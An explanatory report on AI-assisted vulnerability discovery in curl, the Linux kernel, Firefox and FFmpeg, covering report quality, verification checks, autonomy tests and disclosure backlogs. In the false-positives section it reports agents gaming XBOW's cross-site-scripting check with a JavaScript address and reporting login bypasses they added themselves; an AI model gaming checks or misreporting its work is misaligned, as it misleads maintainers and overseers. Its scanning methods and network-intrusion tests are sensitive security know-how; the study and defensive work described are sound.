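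The finds surprised Stenberg because curl's maintainers already ran several static analysers and a fuzzer, and fixed everything these tools reported. He thought the AI tools found bugs the others had missed mainly because they covered more of the code. Older analysers usually examine a particular build of a program, and curl has too many possible combinations of supporting libraries and operating systems for any project to analyse them all. The AI tools read all the source code without building it, including parts that hardly any other tool had examined.

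They also compared the code with its comments and with the rules of the protocols it implemented. One comment described an argument as optional, but the function would crash without it, so the maintainers corrected the comment. curl also broke a rule of Telnet, an old protocol for remote logins. Telnet uses the byte 255 to mark the start of a command, so a sender must double that byte when it occurs in ordinary data, and curl did not. The tool also found that curl's code for TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol, accepted packets from any address instead of only from the server that had answered first, so another computer could have inserted its own content into a download. These finds are some evidence against Kim's view that AI handles specifications badly, though he may have had harder cases in mind.

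Stenberg called all this "more evolution than revolution". Compiler warnings, static analysers and fuzzing had each exposed a new batch of mistakes, and he saw the AI tools as the next in that series. curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release, so another 50 or 100 did not change how the project worked. He added that he might be speaking too early.

He went further in 2026. At the FOSDEM conference that February he praised tools that had found more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed, but Brockmeier also reports him saying that a clever human still had to judge the findings and that AI-written patches were never good. By May, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called AI analysers "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser, though he dismissed much of the excitement about Anthropic's Mythos model as marketing. He estimated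 that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months and to a dozen or more CVEs, all of them for familiar kinds of flaws.

Stenberg went from complaining about false reports to complaining about exaggerated ones. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report was so wrong that its proposed patch would have created the flaw it described. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91 percent), but only 5 (11 percent) were vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

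Stenberg has some commercial ties to the subject. He sells support for curl, the project has accepted free scans from AI companies, and AISLE publishes his endorsement on its website. He has also criticised these companies' products in public, which makes him more credible than their customers usually are.

### Linux and other open-source projects

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel and sits on its security team, saw the change later. In a March 2026 interview, he recalled that months earlier the kernel project had been getting AI reports that were obviously wrong. "It was kind of funny. It didn't really worry us", he said (quoted in Willison, 2026). About a month before the interview, "the world switched", and open-source projects began receiving good AI-assisted reports.

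He also tried a model himself, with what he called a really stupid prompt. According to PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs*, it returned 60 problems with a fix for each. About 40 of the fixes were right, and the rest were wrong but still pointed to relatively real problems. The trial was informal, and he did not say how many of the problems affected security.

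Kroah-Hartman works for the Linux Foundation, through which Anthropic has offered open-source projects access to its models, but other kernel developers described the same change. Willy Tarreau, a long-time kernel maintainer, said that reports to the security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day within two years. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* adds that most of the reports were solid. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained about duplicates and people who forwarded findings they did not understand.

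Hanno Böck, who is known for finding vulnerabilities, is a clearer example of a sceptic who changed his view. Posting as hanno (2026), he admitted that he was probably biased towards stories of AI failing. One or two valid reports had not impressed him, and neither had Anthropic's finds in Firefox. He thought a well-funded team of experts could have found bugs there without AI. He changed his mind because good reports were turning up everywhere. He wrote that he was "running out of reasons" to doubt that the tools had become very good at finding vulnerabilities, though he kept his wider worries about AI.

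A developer of systemd, the software that starts and manages most Linux systems, replied that the quality of reports to the project had risen sharply in late 2025. But he said language models do not understand a complicated security model (a project's rules about who may do what), so they present real bugs as security issues. Böck answered that people have the same difficulty and often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

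### Thomas Ptacek's forecast

Thomas Ptacek, who found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for 15 years, is not one of the sceptics who changed their view. He wrote that he had felt "mixed sympathies" for maintainers who complained about slop, though he accepted that their complaints were accurate. In March 2026, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, he predicted that within months people would do much, perhaps most, of the field's important work by pointing an agent at source code and asking it for unknown flaws.

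Ptacek relied heavily on a conversation with Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, whose team had used the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model to find 500 serious vulnerabilities. Carlini's script goes through every file in a project, each time asking the model to start from that file and find an exploitable flaw. This spreads the search across the code. A second script gives each report back to the model and asks it to confirm that the flaw is exploitable. Ptacek put the success rate at almost 100 percent.

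That number comes from a company that sells the model, and it did not hold for curl, where maintainers accepted only 11 percent of the vulnerabilities claimed by Anthropic's scanner in November. The two cases differ, since curl is unusually well tested and Anthropic has not said which model the scanner uses. Ptacek was more accurate about volume. He warned maintainers to expect a steady supply of real flaws, and by November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, well above the 50 or so Stenberg had predicted in April. But Ptacek had also expected severe flaws, and curl rates very few of its flaws as severe.

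Ptacek described his forecast to other veteran researchers, whom he did not name, and none disagreed with its direction. One thought that layers of defence would keep exploitation difficult even when flaws were easy to find, and that people who combined agents with program analysis tools would get the best results. Another expected agents to produce variations on published techniques, but doubted that they could rediscover the many techniques that experts have never written down.

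### Changed minds or better tools

| Person | Earlier view | What moved them | Doubt they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan | Results fell short of the hype | o3's new Linux flaw, May 2025 | Roughly 50 useless reports for each good one |
| Kim | Models were unusable | Newer models could follow renamed code, 2024 | Cost, speed, and the need for traditional analysis |
| Brown | Heavy reliance on AI would fail | Good patches and fuzzer inputs during the contest | Models suit only small, well-defined tasks |
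| Stenberg | No valid AI-assisted report by May 2025 | Reports from Big Sleep, Rogers and Fort, August to October 2025 | Poor patches and exaggerated severity |
| Kroah-Hartman | AI reports were obviously wrong | Good reports across many projects, early 2026 | A third of the patches he tried were wrong |
| Böck | Individual finds were unimpressive | The number and spread of good reports, early 2026 | Wider worries about AI |

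Kim and Böck come closest to having reversed their views. Stenberg's case is different, because in May 2025 he was counting the reports curl had received. He had expected useful tools to appear since January 2024, and they did in the autumn of 2025.

Better models explain part of the change. Heelan also ran his smaller test on two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the flaw in 100 runs, while the later Sonnet 3.7 found it 3 times and o3 found it 8 times. Chance could explain the gap between 3 and 8, but probably not the one between 0 and 8. Kim's repeated benchmark also supports this explanation.

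In 2025 it also mattered who was using the tools. Curl received Rogers's lists in the same months as many low-quality AI-generated reports. Stenberg called "a good tool in the hands of a competent person" a powerful combination, and Rogers had compared several products before choosing the one he rated highest.

Skilled users are a weaker explanation for 2026, when reports improved generally. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report to curl now involved AI and that slop was no longer a problem. Kroah-Hartman did not know whether the tools had improved or more people had started looking. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg said the change was "primarily because the tooling has improved". The end of curl's bug bounty may have put off people who were only after money, but it cannot explain the same change at projects such as the Linux kernel.

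The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had only returned to its old level of 15 to 16 percent. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025 and more than four times the rate of earlier years, so curl confirmed more than four times as many vulnerabilities than in those years. A larger share of the remaining reports also described real bugs.

Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, and people from at least 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed no change had little reason to answer. Even Ryan, who had criticised Heelan for writing that a model could reason, agreed that language models would have a role in finding bugs.

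## The remaining doubts about false positives, autonomy and scale

By the spring of 2026, few maintainers disputed that language models could find real bugs. Maintainers still argued about how many of those bugs were vulnerabilities, how much of the work people had to do, and who should fix them all.

### False positives and automatic checks

At the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who builds agents at XBOW, gave the statistical reason for distrust that the Aardvark example illustrates: when flaws are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct reports. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* compares this to a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Only about 1 percent of positive results would be correct.

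Letting the model run commands does not solve the problem of false positives. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent treated a password file as stolen from a server, but a quoting mistake in its command had made it read the file on its own machine.

XBOW therefore requires the agent to supply evidence for each finding, and ordinary code, rather than the model, decides whether the finding is real. One method is to hide a long random string, called a canary, where no attacker should be able to read it, such as on the server's disk or in another user's private profile. The string is too long to guess, so an agent that returns it must have gained access. Another check covers SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The agent provides two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another for five seconds. XBOW's code sends both again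 and measures the difference in response time.

Suppose a model flags 5,100 suspected flaws, of which 100 are real, which is about the ratio Heelan reported for his larger o3 test. If the check passes 90 of the real flaws and one in 1,000 of the false ones, 95 reports remain, of which 90 (95 percent) are correct. The improvement comes entirely from the check, a program that discards nearly all the model's mistakes before anyone has to read them but also rejects ten real flaws.

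Agents also found ways to pass the checks without finding a flaw. To test for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser, XBOW opened a web address the agent supplied and looked for a pop-up message. One agent submitted an address that was a line of JavaScript, so the pop-up appeared without any flaw in the target. Canaries are harder to cheat, but they cannot show whether a behaviour is intended. Some home storage products, for example, deliberately let users read every file on the device.

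Nicholas Carlini's team at Anthropic used crashes to check that the bugs Claude Opus 4.6 found were real. They built Firefox with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory, and asked the model for inputs that would trigger it. They sent Mozilla 122 such inputs, and Mozilla confirmed that every one exposed a bug, he said on Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026). Mozilla still had to work out which bugs mattered for security, and about 22 of them, or 18 percent, received CVEs. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Mozilla rated 14 vulnerabilities as high severity.

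A crash also doesn't always indicate a real vulnerability. Most of the 500 vulnerabilities that impressed Ptacek came from an older project, in which Carlini's team gave the model the test programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Some of the crashes the model found could never happen in the real program, and others came from mistakes in the test programs.

Many serious flaws cause no crash. In Ghost, a publishing system similar to WordPress, Opus 4.6 found an SQL injection that let anyone without an account create an administrator account and take over the site. Carlini had no automatic check for this kind of flaw, so he relied on a second copy of the model to test each report on a clean installation. This caught a common mistake, in which an agent adds a login bypass while debugging and later reports it as a vulnerability. Carlini then reviewed the most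 severe findings himself because he was "still very paranoid" that the model would lie to him.

His method goes further than Dolan-Gavitt thought safe in 2025, when he wrote that language models "cannot (yet) be trusted to validate their own findings". A scan of curl in May 2026 supports this caution. Someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model ran it on about 178,000 lines of code, and the model reread the source to check each suspected flaw. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed roughly twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model was much less reliable at judging whether a behaviour was a vulnerability than at finding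 bugs.

This also helps explain why Anthropic's own figures look so much better than curl's. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws that Anthropic's models had found and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 percent), according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The firms count a finding as valid even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the project does not promise protection against that kind of attack. Curl's maintainers would not count some of these findings as vulnerabilities.

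In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a set of slides from 2026, Kroah-Hartman gives a higher error rate, writing that the "best" models are still wrong a quarter of the time. The slide does not separate false findings from bad fixes. Either way, someone who checks the output can tolerate that rate, but it is a burden on someone who receives the output unchecked.

### Which jobs people still do

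Companies often call their systems autonomous, but finding and removing a vulnerability takes several jobs, and AI has taken over some more than others.

| Job | In 2025 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People, sometimes with a model's help | People choose the project, and models can choose where to start in the code |
| Searching | Agents, usually inside elaborate custom systems | Agents, often with a short prompt |
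| Confirming | Automatic checks and people | Automatic checks, second models and people |
| Reporting | People | Mostly people |
| Fixing | Maintainers, with a few AI-written patches | Maintainers, with many AI-written patches |

The search for vulnerabilities has changed most. In 2025 Heelan selected the files and told o3 which type of flaw to look for. To find crashes, Carlini needed about ten lines of script and an isolated copy of the program. For publishing systems such as Ghost, he used one prompt of perhaps 30 lines, which Claude had written and which did not explain what an SQL injection was. A model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and his script then went through the files one by one, skipping those rated 1 or 2.

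The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how far a model could get with only a goal, and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike in its earlier tests, the institute had planted no way in. The models started on a machine with access to the network but no login details for it, and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research department.

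GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments and built their own tools.

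The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against misuse.
- Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks or responding to them.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
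- A router error let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines they were meant to break into first.

On the other hand, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models had no internet access and that the institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The network was also small, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. The test is strong evidence that a model can search and confirm what it finds without human help when success is easy to verify, as with a recovered password. People still chose the target, and the models did not have to report or repair anything.

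Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is closer to ordinary vulnerability discovery because it covers unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy tasks, 30 percent of the medium and 39 percent of the hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 to 17 percent at each level. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite". The newer model therefore often succeeds on its own against difficult targets, but still fails on most of them.

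Reporting vulnerabilities is still slow and still depends on people. In 2025 Dolan-Gavitt's team ran XBOW's agent on web applications from Docker Hub, a public store of packaged software, and reported 174 vulnerabilities. About 650 more issues were waiting, and he wrote that tracking down maintainers and sending reports had been the hardest part to automate. Anthropic now pays six outside firms to reproduce findings and write reports, and calls this human review the slowest step in its process. But of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by November 2026, 3,225 (63 percent) came directly from Anthropic without this review, partly because some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic's disclosure policy says that a human researcher has "generally" confirmed each report, while its dashboard warns that the direct ones may contain false positives.

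Linux's formal rules allow AI to write a patch, but only a person may sign it off and take legal responsibility for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that by November 2026, BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, was getting more AI-written fixes than bug reports.

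### Reports per real flaw

When one curl report in six was valid, maintainers rejected five reports for each real vulnerability. When the share fell to between one in 20 and one in 30, the range Stenberg gave in February 2026, they rejected 19 to 29. The effort wasted per vulnerability probably grew even faster than the number of rejections, because fluent false reports also take longer to reject.

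Stenberg had tried banning the senders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough. He blamed the money. curl paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, which he thought was why senders called every flaw critical. curl closed the bounty in January 2026, but on 4 February he wrote that this might not make much difference. Brockmeier reported that an audience member at Stenberg's FOSDEM talk described a 600 percent increase in reports to a project that had never offered a bounty.

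Once the share of valid reports had recovered, curl's maintainers were again rejecting roughly five reports for each vulnerability. But so many more reports were arriving that the better quality did not reduce their workload.

The Linux kernel's security team saw the same change. According to Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), the team used to receive two or three reports a week. In 2025 that rose to perhaps ten a week, and the additional reports were all slop. In 2026 it rose to between five and ten a day, and so many of the reports were good that the team had to bring in more maintainers. The team also began to see duplicates every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

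Duplicates multiply because many people run similar tools on the same code and report to a private mailing list, where they cannot see what others have sent. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". He argued that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", and the kernel's new rules called for reporting them publicly. Public reports give attackers early notice of a flaw, but secrecy did little to protect users if attackers could find the flaw with the same tools. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the rules as revised in late November also allow no embargo (an agreed period of secrecy) for such bugs. The kernel team has also begun to document which attacks it defends against, asks reporters for a first patch, and has funding for a full-time developer to help with security reports.

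By the autumn of 2026, Linux kernel developers were fixing many more flaws with CVE numbers in each release. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500, Linux 7.0 more than 1,000 and Linux 7.2 more than 1,500, according to a Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). The rise does not mean that the kernel has become less safe, because these flaws were repaired and many were old. The kernel team also assigns CVE numbers very freely. In November, Torvalds thought that the surge in AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

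Elsewhere the backlog was still growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these reports were recent, and Anthropic does not hear of every fix. But in May, according to a text reposted by longform.social, Anthropic said that some maintainers were asking it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

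Duplicates inflate such totals too. Anthropic lowered its November count after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated each other, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The security company VulnCheck also noticed that maintainers had released fixes for several flaws before Anthropic reported them. In one case, AISLE had found an OpenSSL vulnerability and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

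### FFmpeg, Google and who should write the fix

Volunteers write most of FFmpeg, a free audio and video library used in Chrome, Firefox and the VLC media player. In August 2025 one of its developers, Michael Niedermayer (2025), told colleagues that a continuous stream of security issues, including AI-generated reports from Google's Big Sleep, was one reason version 8.0 was late.

The dispute became public in late October. Big Sleep had found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format used in LucasArts's 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw but called the report "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. They were objecting to a trillion-dollar company using AI to search volunteers' hobby code and then expecting the volunteers to do the repairs, not claiming that the report was false. Google also announces that it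 has found a vulnerability within a week of reporting it, and sets a 90-day deadline after which it publishes the details whether or not a patch exists.

Google had a reasonable case for reporting the flaw. An attacker can choose an obscure format because nobody maintains it, and any program that still decodes the format may be exposed. But that doesn't settle who should pay for the repair, and AI makes the question harder because it reduces the work of finding flaws faster than the work of fixing them.

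FFmpeg's reaction to Anthropic in April 2026 suggests that the missing patch mattered more than the use of AI. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), FFmpeg thanked the company because "there are real patches they sent" and added that humans seemed to have written them. Anthropic's policy is to include a possible patch when its tools can produce one, and to contact a project before sending it large numbers of findings. Including a patch helps only if the patch is good, and Stenberg wrote in May that the patches AI tools offered usually did not fix a problem completely.

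### Unknown flaws and unpatched systems

Michał Zalewski, who created the widely used fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop, thinks his profession has long exaggerated the practical importance of finding vulnerabilities. On Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), he called the technology real and amazing, but he argued that attackers generally did not need unknown flaws to break into companies, so having five times as many would not change much. Companies run software that is years out of date, do not know everything they own, and employ people who fall for deceptive emails. He also pointed out that defenders can search their code with the same tools as attackers. He saw no such balance in email fraud, where AI makes convincing messages much easier to write than to stop.

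The hosts mostly agreed about the best-defended products. One said that a shortage of unknown flaws had never limited attacks, because few people wanted to use them and most attackers went after unpatched systems. Thomas Ptacek, a co-host, thought that cheaper flaws in Chrome might change little, since the governments that wanted them already had them. But a host who works on Chrome defended the search for flaws, even though attackers compromise few Chrome users. He said browsers would become as unsafe as they were around 2000 if the work stopped.

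The discussion also covered less valuable targets, such as ordinary people's devices. Criminals who now run telephone scams might find these worth attacking once AI made exploitation cheap. Zalewski accepted that AI makes attacks easier, but considered this a change of degree.

Kroah-Hartman's slides include figures that count against Zalewski's view. They list the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. A negative average means that attacks tend to begin before a fix is available, when even a company that patches immediately is exposed. However, the slides give no source for these numbers, and the average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. It also doesn't measure how many break-ins still begin with an old flaw that the victim could have patched.

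The growing number of fixes also makes Zalewski's problem harder, because every company that runs Linux has to install the fixes in each new kernel. Anthropic counts a vulnerability as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.
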